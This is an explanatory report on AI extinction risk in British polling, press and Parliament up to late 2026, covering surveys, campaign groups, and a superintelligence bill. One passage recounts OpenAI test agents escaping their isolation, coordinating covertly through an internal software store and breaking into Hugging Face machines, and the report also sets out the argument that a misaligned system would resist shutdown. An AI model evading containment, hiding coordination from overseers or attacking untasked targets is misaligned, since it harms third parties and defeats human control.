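# AI extinction risk in British public opinion, the media and Parliament, and the campaigns to change minds about it

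## The claim, the actors and the main events since 2023

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Before 2023 the idea had little place in British politics. By the end of 2026 pollsters were asking the public about it, newspapers had put it on their front pages, a bill to prohibit the most dangerous systems was before MPs, and the prime minister had warned a parliamentary committee that AI could move beyond human control. Campaign groups worked for this change, but their contribution is hard to measure because so much happened in the AI industry over the same years.

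### What the claim is

Extinction risk is the narrower possibility that everyone dies, and most polls and campaign statements use this wording. A survey question about extinction therefore misses the worry of someone who fears that machines will permanently take every important decision out of human hands but doubts that anyone would die as a result.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. But according to Mondaq (2026), a site that republishes law firms' articles, a bill now in the Commons uses the word for any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" by evading or disabling the authorities. The bill could therefore cover a narrow system and exclude a far more intelligent one, because its definition depends on whether a system can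 cause such damage.

Job losses, biased decisions and deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) differ from extinction in that they already happen, investigators can count the people affected, and governments can correct course afterwards. Human extinction would be irreversible and has no past cases to study, so evidence about the risk has to come from argument, experiments on today's weaker systems and expert judgement. This is a large part of why intelligent people interpret the evidence so differently.

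### Why researchers disagree

The case for worry starts with how companies make AI models. Developers train a modern model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet look inside it to confirm what it has learned to pursue. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the task of making a model pursue what people intend. Companies also use their models to help build the next ones. If models came to do this without people, a process known as recursive self-improvement, their capabilities might grow faster than anyone could check them. A system far more capable than its makers, and pursuing something they did not intend, would have a reason to resist correction, because it could not reach its goal if someone switched it off. Competition discourages companies from pausing to check their models, since they would lose ground to rivals that carried on.

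The evidence for these steps is uneven. On self-improvement, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, so he can see things that outsiders cannot, but he is also describing his own business. On alignment, the Straits Times article *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. There is only reasoning to support the last step, from a system that nobody controls to the death of everyone.

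Most of those who give the warning accept that it concerns future systems. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over the issue in September 2026, told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction" because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% but called the risk from present models low. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These figures are personal degrees of belief rather than observed frequencies, and two people who both say "10%"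 may have different scenarios and dates in mind.

Sceptics reject different steps of the argument. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models lack the understanding of the world that human-level intelligence needs, and that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate. Other critics object to the attention the forecast gets, without disputing the forecast itself. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender have argued since early 2023 that talk of hypothetical catastrophe draws regulators away from harms that companies are causing now. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the same choice for British legislators, between hypothetical catastrophe and present harm. Its examples of present harm include a false AI intelligence report that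 might have escalated into warfare, and effects on mental health.

Critics also question the companies' motives. According to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026), they accuse Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the dominant firms. Axios's reporters spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies and found them "increasingly spooked", but conceded that the warnings were vague and impossible to validate. The accusation has some force against a chief executive and less against an employee who resigns and asks governments to consider a temporary ban on improving the models, but it does not settle whether the warning is true in either case.

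### The bodies that recur

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its annual budget is roughly eight times that of its American counterpart, based on figures in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). It has no legal power to demand access to a model. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release, according to a legal overview on Mondaq.

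ControlAI is a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and runs. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide while leaving other AI development alone, and it puts much of its effort into briefing lawmakers. PauseAI UK is the British branch of a volunteer movement that began in 2023. Its members protest, write to their MPs and call for an international halt to training the most powerful systems until developers can show that those systems are safe.

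YouGov polls members of a large online panel, and Ipsos's surveys include a long-standing monthly index of the issues Britons name as the most important facing the country. Both pollsters also run commissioned polls, including for campaign groups, so readers may want to check who paid for a question and who worded it.

### From the extinction statement to the autumn of 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement proposed no policy, which helped people who agreed on little else to sign it.

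Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, said in October 2023 that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI altogether, but that Britain would not rush to regulate. On 1 and 2 November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there acknowledging AI's potential for catastrophic harm. The government also launched AISI at the summit, but the summit created no legal duties for companies.

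Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In July, after Labour had won the election, the government said in the King's Speech (its list of planned laws) that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. No such bill followed under Keir Starmer. Parliament was occupied instead with AI and copyright, which dominated the last exchanges between the two Houses over a data bill. Mondaq does not expect another King's Speech before late 2027.

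Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 without a general election, since a British governing party can change its leader, and so the prime minister, between elections. WXXI News' *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026) reported that in his first remarks he promised help with the cost of living and an end to rough sleeping.

The next day OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*, recounts the events from the company's later technical report. The agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got round the controls that isolated them from the internet and turned an internal software store into a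 message board, which they used to coordinate without human direction. They then found Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July.

Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he was troubled that the agents had attacked targets no one had asked them to attack, and he worried that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. That would cost hundreds of billions of dollars but fall far short of extinction. The incident is evidence that developers can lose control of agents during a test, but much weaker evidence about what happens after that. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised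 three organisations, which it blamed on a misunderstanding with a testing partner rather than any attempt by the models to escape.

Staff at AI companies then issued new warnings. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. It counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated resignation or mass statement since 2023. On 8 September Coxon wrote on X that the people who make AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Hubinger publicly agreed within hours, adding that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Coxon's post reached far more people than the other warnings.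 A second Fortune article (2026), two days later, put its views above 150 million.

On the same day, 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the superintelligence bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Coxon's post therefore cannot have prompted the bill, though it may have brought it much more attention.

Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He wrote that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones might misbehave. He still did not want one. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation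 that would include speed limits on self-improvement, but again described stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable". ControlAI shares Amodei's fear but wants superintelligent AI banned. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argued that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction.

Burnham's government worked mainly through diplomacy. At Labour's autumn conference he promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to develop a global code on AI. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a technology lawyer whom Breese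 cites, thought this overstated the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the copyright owners but is not banned from training. On 30 November Burnham used stronger language, telling MPs that the technology was at a tipping point, but his remedy was still an international compact.

### How Parliament can act on it

Most laws begin as government bills, and a government with a majority can usually pass them. A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister. The Commons gives such bills only a few Fridays in each session, and opponents can often stop one by talking until time runs out. These bills rarely become law without government support, and sponsors often introduce them more for publicity and pressure than to change the law. A bill is formally introduced at first reading, and the first debate on whether it is a good idea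 comes at second reading.

An amendment to a bill already going through Parliament has a better chance of becoming law than a separate bill, but it must fit the subject of the bill it changes. In 2026, members of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, tried to amend a cybersecurity bill to create an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems or data centres. The government rejected the idea. Peers can pass an amendment against the government's wishes, but the Commons can then remove it.

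Other tools don't change the law. In a Lords debate, peers speak on a chosen subject and a minister has to reply, which puts the government's position on record. A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs, peers or both that questions witnesses and publishes recommendations. Ministers normally respond to the recommendations but need not accept them. The Liaison Committee, which heard Burnham in November, consists mainly of the chairs of the Commons committees. An early day motion is a short text that MPs sign to show support. The Commons almost never debates one, so it works much like a petition among MPs.

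A constituency surgery is a session, outside parliamentary procedure, at which an MP meets local residents, usually by appointment. Any voter can use one to raise AI. There is no public transcript, so other people generally learn of a meeting only if the voter, the MP or a campaign group reports it.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Polls can show how many people say they are worried when asked. They are less good at showing salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind unprompted and how it ranks against others. To measure that, researchers need open-ended questions, where respondents must name the issue themselves. Breakdowns by age, sex or politics show who worries, but not why. Experiments that show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers come closer to explaining why, but the setting is artificial and researchers usually don't check whether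 the effect lasts.

Researchers study the press through content analysis, sorting a sample of articles by fixed rules. They may count how often extinction comes up, or identify the frame each article uses, meaning what it presents as the problem, who it holds responsible and what it suggests doing. This shows what readers could have seen, but not whether it influenced them. Close study of coverage around a single event cannot show that either, though it can show which people and organisations journalists relied on.

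Hansard, the official record of debates, shows what a parliamentarian said and when, and sometimes the reason they gave, but it doesn't cover private conversations. The campaigns' own records fill some of that gap with counts of briefings, letters and signatures. However, the groups that compile them have an interest in the result, and someone who signs after a meeting may have been influenced more by that week's news than by the meeting. Separating these influences is especially hard in 2026 because the Hugging Face break-in, the change of prime minister, the introduction of ControlAI's bill, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all fell within nine weeks.

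## What national polls show about concern over human extinction

Pollsters have asked Britons about AI and human survival since at least 2016, and the results run from 5% to almost two-thirds. Opinion has changed over those ten years, but much of the spread comes from the questions measuring different things. A person can believe that AI might wipe out humanity without worrying much about it, or want a pause in AI development because of their job without having a view on extinction.

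### YouGov's list of possible catastrophes

YouGov has several times shown people a list of threats and asked which, "if any", were the most likely to cause human extinction, allowing up to three choices. The list in YouGov (2022) had ten named threats, from nuclear war to an alien invasion. Of the 1,747 adults in Great Britain who answered between 21 and 23 January 2022, 43% chose nuclear war, 42% climate change, 30% a pandemic and 25% a meteor or asteroid. Only 7% chose "robots / artificial intelligence", the same share as chose a solar flare and less than half the share that chose the bees dying out.

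AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 17% in YouGov (2023), published in early June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement. Nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%) were still well ahead.

The article describes AI as the only threat whose figure had risen in the previous 15 months. This seems inconsistent with the January 2022 tables, which put nuclear war at 43%, because a rise from 43% to 55% is larger than AI's. YouGov dates its earlier figure to February 2022, so it may have asked the question again that month, when Russia invaded Ukraine and fear of nuclear war presumably jumped. If it didn't, the article is mistaken. AI's rise is ten points in either case.

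People who pick a threat from this list do not necessarily expect it to happen. In January 2022, only 9% thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, and 57% thought it very unlikely. When asked how long humans would take to die out, 3% said less than 100 years and 23% said never. The share expecting an extinction event in their lifetime was still 9–11% in 2023, even though the share choosing AI as a cause had more than doubled.

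YouGov also asked whether the government should be developing "realistic contingency plans" for each threat. For AI, 43% said yes in January 2022 and 64% in 2023. YouGov puts the rise since 2016 at 37 points, which implies a starting figure of about 27%. Support for planning also rose by nine points for nuclear war, five for meteorites and between one and three for pandemics, earthquakes and climate change. A little of AI's rise may reflect greater public anxiety in general, but most of it seems specific to AI. However, people can support planning for a threat without thinking it likely to cause extinction. In 2022, 15% wanted the government to plan for an alien invasion, which only 2% had chosen as a likely cause of extinction.

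### What people name without a list

In *British public perception of existential risks* (2024), Elsey and Moss asked people to "list three things" that they thought "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". The question was open-ended, which avoided suggesting answers as a list of risks would. Elsey and Moss work at Rethink Priorities, an American research group, and wanted to know how aware the public was of AI risk partly to judge how to do outreach about it.

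The survey ran from 31 July to 2 August 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Usable answers came from 1,452 adults in Great Britain. They did not know the subject before they started, so an interest in extinction could not have drawn them to the survey. A small language model sorted the answers into categories and a human coder checked its work. Elsey and Moss then weighted the results to match the adult population by age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote at the 2024 general election.

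Elsey and Moss estimate that 9% of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, then nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids at 25%. Natural disasters were at 10%. When they merged related categories, 75% had mentioned war or weapons of mass destruction and 65% climate change or another environmental problem. The AI category included robots but excluded vaguer answers such as "technology", so 9% could be slightly low.

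Respondents had to give three answers whatever they thought of the chances, and Elsey and Moss did not ask how likely each cause was, so the 9% figure does not measure how many Britons expect AI to kill everyone. In an earlier survey by their organisation, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. If British opinion varies as widely, a single percentage describes it poorly.

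The demographic results for AI are weak because only about 130 people (9% of 1,452) mentioned it, which leaves few in each party or ethnic group. Men tended to mention AI more often than women, but the data are compatible with no difference. Education made no clear difference. People of ethnicities other than White or Asian tended to mention AI more than White respondents did, and nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics less.

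Reform UK's voters tended to be the most likely to name AI, which surprised Elsey and Moss because the party's manifesto had raised no concerns about it. They suspect that the survey's format may be responsible, because Reform voters were much less likely to write down climate change, which left more of them with space for a less obvious threat. The survey did not ask people to rate every threat separately, which would have shown whether Reform voters really are more worried about AI.

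The patterns are clearer for the more common answers. Men were more likely than women to name nuclear weapons and less likely to name climate change. People with more education were also more likely to name nuclear weapons. Labour and Liberal Democrat voters were more likely than Conservative and Reform voters to name climate change, and people who had not voted were especially unlikely to. Older people named climate change slightly less often. The statistical model's coefficient is −0.07 for every five years of age, so a 20-year gap multiplies the odds by about 0.76. If 58% of one age group named climate change, about 51% of a group 20 years older would, other things being equal.

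The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, had asked a similar open question in the United States and the Netherlands. About 7% of American respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI, and the British figure lies between the two. All these surveys relied on people who had opted in to online research, and Elsey and Moss warn that such people may differ from the public in ways that weighting does not correct.

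### What comes to mind, and what worries people

People who would name AI as a cause of extinction may still seldom think of that risk when AI comes up. In November 2023, in the week of the Bletchley Park summit on catastrophic AI risk, YouGov reported that 18% of Britons thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI was mentioned, while 50% thought first of its effect on everyday life, such as jobs and society. When YouGov asked the same question in May, the figures were 17% and 52%. The summit and the coverage leading up to it had made no measurable difference to what people thought of first.

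The 17% in May and the 17% who chose AI from the list of extinction threats come from different questions, and the overlap between the two groups could be small.

AI also competes with other issues for people's attention. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) reported that 88% of people called the cost of living an important issue facing the country, 78% the health service and 70% the economy. The fieldwork ran from 3 to 28 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. Most voters therefore have other issues on their minds when a campaigner or an MP wants to talk about extinction. But people could choose several issues, so these figures do not mean that worry about bills had displaced worry about AI.

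For its daily question on 14 October 2026, YouGov asked more narrowly which item on a list people considered "the biggest threat to the UK". Someone who answers "AI" to that could easily be thinking of cyberattacks. And a person who does fear extinction from AI might choose a nearer danger, because the question is about the country and allows only one answer.

Many people are afraid of AI, but this is weak evidence that they worry about extinction. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026, and 41% said they were afraid of AI. The survey was mainly about work, so some of them may have been afraid of losing their jobs.

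### The polls of September 2026

Public First, a British research company, polled six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The poll began five days after Coxon's resignation post and one day after Amodei called for a slower pace, so it measured opinion when the warnings were most prominent. According to Clubic, a French technology site, the poll questioned more than 2,000 adults online in each country. Respondents could call the destruction of humanity by AI almost certain, or call the risk significant, moderate, very small or non-existent.

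Close to two-thirds of British adults saw at least a moderate risk, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the poll. About 51% wanted to pause development, and 53% were willing to see Britain fall behind other countries if that made AI safer. Respondents in Britain and the other five countries also tended to think that AI company staff who say "AI will kill us all" are sincere rather than promoting their products.

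The two-thirds figure is less alarming if many of the people it counts answered "moderate". In the American sample described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% called humanity's destruction almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Leaving out the last group lowers the total from 63% to 37%. Britain's split may be different, but its two-thirds figure also includes the "moderate" answers.

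Support for a pause in Britain, reported as 51%, could be slightly under half. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, gives the unrounded figure as 50.8%, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The question also had awkward wording. People chose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it because of the significant benefits. Neither option suits someone who wants a pause because they dislike today's AI.

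Opinium, another polling company, asked about a pause later that month in a poll for the radio station LBC. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 37% wanted developers to pause work on the most powerful systems "until stronger safeguards are in place" and a further 18% wanted them to stop altogether. LBC gives neither the sample size nor the full question, which makes the poll harder to assess. The combined 55% is close to Public First's 51%. Public First didn't offer the option of stopping altogether, and people who wanted that probably chose the pause. The two polls therefore seem to have found similar support for at least a pause, despite their different headline figures.

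The main results are below. Quotation marks show the published wording, and the rest of each question is a paraphrase.

| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | YouGov, British adults | Which threats on a list are "the most likely to cause human extinction"? Up to three answers | Robots/AI 5% |
| 21–23 January 2022 | YouGov, 1,747 adults in Great Britain | The same | Robots/AI 7% |
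| Published June 2023 | YouGov, British adults | The same | Robots/AI 17% |
| May 2023 | YouGov, British adults | First thought when AI comes up | Humanity's survival 17%; everyday effects 52% |
| Published November 2023 | YouGov, British adults | The same | Humanity's survival 18%; everyday effects 50% |
| 31 July–2 August 2024 | Elsey and Moss, 1,452 adults in Great Britain | "List three things" that are "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | AI 9% |
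| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico, over 2,000 UK adults | How great is the risk that AI will "destroy humanity"? | At least moderate: close to two-thirds |
| 13–15 September 2026 | The same | Pause because AI is already good enough, or continue for the benefits? | Pause 51% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | The same | Fall behind other countries for the sake of safer AI, or take risks to keep up? | Fall behind 53% |
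| September 2026 | Opinium for LBC, UK adults | What should happen to development of the most powerful AI? | Pause 37%; stop 18% |
| September 2026 | The same | More or less regulation of AI? | More 69%; less 6% |

### How one opinion can give several answers

Suppose someone thinks nuclear war is the most likely cause of human extinction, followed by climate change, a pandemic and then AI. If pressed, they would give AI a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity this century. But if Rethink Priorities asked them to list three causes, they would give their top three, which leaves AI out. They would pick the same three from YouGov's list.

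On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's post, YouGov asked whether AI "ending all human life" was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The man might well say realistic, because one in twenty is far from impossible. On Public First's scale he could choose "moderate" or "very small", depending on how he reads the words. His opinion doesn't change, but he counts as unconcerned in two of the polls and could count as concerned in the other two.

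The national figures differ roughly as you would expect from this example. In 2024, 9% named AI in answer to an open question, while 17% had picked it from a list in 2023. In 2026, when Public First asked about AI directly, close to two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. The open question came a year after the list but produced a lower figure, so rising concern cannot explain that difference. It could explain part of the gap between 17% and two-thirds, which spans three years and the events of the summer of 2026. Measuring how much it explains would require repeating the 2023 question.

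YouGov's own surveys show more clearly how the choice of question affects the result, because the same people answered different questions at the same time. In January 2022, only 7% chose AI as one of the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 43% wanted the government to plan for it. The two results are consistent, since a threat can merit a plan without being one of the top three. But a newspaper could have used either figure to describe how seriously the public took the danger.

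In the same survey, nuclear war topped the list of threats, narrowly ahead of climate change. But when YouGov grouped the threats and asked people to choose between a technological cause, such as AI or nuclear weapons, and an environmental one, such as climate change or an asteroid, only 27% chose technology and 51% chose the environment.

Elsey and Moss offer two guesses about why more people choose AI from a list than think of it themselves. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, but then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but not write it down for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer.

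The figures of 9% and 17% probably understate how much more often people chose AI from a list than named it unprompted. Nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's chose about two on average. AI therefore made up about 3% of all answers in the open survey and 8 or 9% in YouGov's. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 58% of respondents naming it in the open survey and 38% choosing it from the list, as one would expect for a threat people think of without help.

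A question with only two answers also cannot separate people who think extinction could happen from people who expect it, since both may answer "realistic". Public First's five-step scale is better in this respect, but people who have not thought about a subject often choose the middle option, which here is "moderate".

### Support for regulation, a pause or a ban

Campaigners usually quote polls about policy, and some campaigners pay for these polls. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed British adults for ControlAI and found that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release, and that 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.

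These numbers are striking, but both proposals are easy to agree with. Proof of safety sounds like something people already expect of cars and medicines, and the proposal mentions no downside. It also doesn't define proof. If nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, the requirement could amount to a ban, which some of the 87% might not have wanted. The term "smarter-than-human" gives people a reason for alarm but doesn't specify which systems the law would cover. The bill now in the Commons uses a different test, based on damage to national security, so the 60% is weak evidence of support for that bill.

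Opinium's poll for LBC also suggests that support for a ban is less firm than the ban figure implies. Only 18% wanted development of the most powerful systems to stop when a pause was also an option. The two polls don't directly conflict, since a person can want to prohibit superintelligence but let other advanced AI continue, as ControlAI proposes. But many people who say yes to a ban would probably be content with something milder if the pollster offered it.

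One way to test whether a poll question leads people towards an answer is to compare it with another pollster's question that mentions a drawback. In King's College London's April 2026 survey, two-thirds of the public said AI companies should be closely regulated even if that slows development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. That is still a large majority, though smaller than the 87% in ControlAI's poll, which asked about a different proposal.

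People find it harder to accept falling behind other countries. Public First asked about this in 2024 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that tends to oppose heavy regulation of technology. Center for Data Innovation (2024) describes the choice as between staying at the frontier and developing AI responsibly, "even if that means letting countries like China take the lead". The public favoured responsible development by 43% to 39%. According to Public First, the disagreement cut across demographic groups and political parties.

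ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024), the press release for the same survey, left China out of its description of the question. It described the choice as between moving responsibly "at the expense of speed" and moving fast to stay at the frontier. A reader of the release would think the public was almost evenly divided over speed alone, but the full report describes a question that also involved giving an advantage to a rival state. The reference to China could easily explain much of the difference between this result and the lopsided ones elsewhere.

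*UK Compass*, a report based on a June 2026 survey of 2,774 UK adults, opens with the claim that the public "has already made up its mind on AI". Respondents preferred safety to economic opportunity in all six trade-offs they were given, which concerned independent oversight, digital sovereignty, copyright, child safety, digital identity and access to health service data. The result supports the view that Britons want more regulation in general, but none of the trade-offs was about extinction, and a parent who wants children protected online does not necessarily support limits on frontier models.

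These polls can't show whether a sponsor's wording changed a result, because none of them gave two versions of a question to randomly chosen halves of one sample. Together, they suggest that support for regulation is fairly robust. It persists when people are warned about slower development, and Opinium found 69% for more regulation and 6% for less without suggesting in its published summary that regulation had no drawbacks. People support regulation despite having very low expectations of the regulators. In November 2023, YouGov found that only 14% had confidence in British governments to regulate AI effectively. About half the public supports a pause. Support for a ban depends heavily on what the ban covers and which alternatives people can choose.

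### Which changes over time are real

Only the questions that YouGov repeated allow firm comparisons over time: the list of extinction threats, contingency plans, the chance of an extinction event in one's lifetime, and first thoughts about AI. The results for all of them end before the events of 2026.

Most ways of adding the 2026 polls to the end of these series are wrong. In Public First's polls, the share willing to let other countries get ahead for the sake of responsible AI appears to have risen from 43% in 2024 to 53% in September 2026. But the 2024 poll, as the Center for Data Innovation describes it, named China, and the 2026 poll apparently referred only to other countries. People may have become more cautious, or they may simply mind losing to China more than losing to an unnamed country. The figures of 17% and two-thirds are even less comparable, for the reasons given above.

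YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* concluded in September 2026 that concern had grown. Worry about AI's impact can be about jobs or misinformation as well as extinction, so this finding is consistent with more fear of extinction but does not establish it. The underlying problem, according to Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, is that researchers lack long-running surveys of opinion on AI with standard questions.

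More Britons probably took the extinction claim seriously in September 2026 than in 2023. A minority chose AI from YouGov's list in 2023, and three years later most people rated the risk as moderate or higher, although the questions were different. It is unclear how much of the increase will last, because Public First and Opinium both polled during the same few weeks of intense coverage. Repeating the polls in a quieter month would be a better test of that than polling again the next time coverage is intense.

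No British pollster appears to have published a survey taken after Burnham's warning of 30 November 2026. Any later survey will be hard to interpret, because he gave people a second reason for concern about AI at the same hearing. He told MPs that AI tools had "enabled" the cyberattack that forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline the week before, the Associated Press reported.

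## What makes people worried: survey breakdowns and message experiments

National polls measure how many people are worried, but not what made them worried. Comparing groups within a survey, such as men and women, shows what correlates with concern. An experiment can show what causes it, because researchers randomly assign the messages people read. Britain has many surveys, nearly all about AI in general, and very few experiments.

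### Jobs, fairness and everyday harms

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports on four groups that Opinium surveyed in April 2026: 2,000 members of the public, about 1,000 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses. Of the public, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI. 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates, while 17% thought it would create at least as many as it eliminates. Half of the public expected widespread job losses to cause something worse than a normal recession, because AI would keep improving and taking jobs before workers could recover.

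People also doubt that they will share in the gains. Only 7% of the public in the same study expected the gains to be distributed fairly across society, according to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, and around six in ten people in almost every group thought the benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large corporations. In *UK Compass* (YouGov fieldwork, December 2025), 68% said AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and 10% said the working or middle class. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons are not fans of AI companies.

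People surveyed about work will mostly mention worries about work, so such surveys are weak evidence that fear for jobs drives concern about AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), the ministry responsible for AI, asked about risks more widely. It wrote to randomly chosen addresses and got usable answers from 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. Inaccurate information was the most common concern (74%), followed by privacy and security (69%), the spread of false or misleading information (64%) and job losses (63%). Only 3% had no concerns. Random sampling avoids the opt-in problem of online panels, though only about 21% of the adults at the chosen addresses took part.

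None of the six most common concerns in the DSIT survey was about extinction. Most were problems that people had already experienced or read about. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* has a similar ranking, with irresponsible use (75%) and misinformation (74%) at the top. The DSIT survey also found that 80% wanted legislation to make AI systems safer, but respondents could take "safer" to mean anything from reducing scams to preventing a loss of control.

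In the King's study, worry about job losses was similar among workers (69%), students (68%) and employers (63%). Optimism varied far more, with 43% of students agreeing that AI is positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public. Yet students were also the most likely to think AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest (34%, against 22% of the public). So agreeing that AI is positive for humanity does not mean expecting a smooth transition, and it is an even poorer guide to views on extinction. A student who expects AI to cure diseases but gives it a 5% chance of killing everyone could reasonably agree or disagree with the statement.

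### What people raised with an AI interviewer

Surveys with fixed answers limit what people can say, so YouGov had an AI system interview 1,263 UK adults between 15 and 30 April 2026. The system first asked each person what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. It then chose follow-up questions based on their answers, up to a total of 12. YouGov sorted the conversations into 14 themes.

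Productivity came up most often, in 53% of interviews. Misuse such as scams and deepfakes came up in 32%, jobs in 31%, and safety and catastrophic risk in 26%. YouGov scored the tone of each theme from 0 to 10. Jobs and catastrophic risk both got 2.9, a very negative score.

YouGov's 26% is higher than the 9% whom Elsey and Moss estimated would name AI as a likely cause of extinction, but YouGov's theme also includes weaponisation and military use. It would therefore count someone who objected to autonomous drones but had never thought about human extinction. The opening question probably affected the result too, since people may raise their largest complaints when addressing the boss. The participants had all agreed to chat with an AI interviewer, and YouGov says they don't represent the country.

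People who raised catastrophic risk mentioned it about six times each, which YouGov takes to mean that it filled at least half of their interviews. They may have kept mentioning it because it mattered to them, or because the interviewer kept asking about it.

### Age, sex, education and party

Among recent British survey questions with a published discussion of age, the closest to one about existential risk comes from the same YouGov panel. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. That figure includes the 29% of all adults who were "very" concerned. YouGov noted concern in every generation but gave age figures only for the use of AI and trust in it. For most other breakdowns, one has to rely on questions about general concern, and the smaller amount of evidence about extinction often shows a different pattern.

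| Characteristic | Concern about AI in general (*UK Compass*) | Evidence about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 63% concerned at 18–24, 58% at 35–44, 78% at 55 and over | YouGov, December 2025: concern in all generations |
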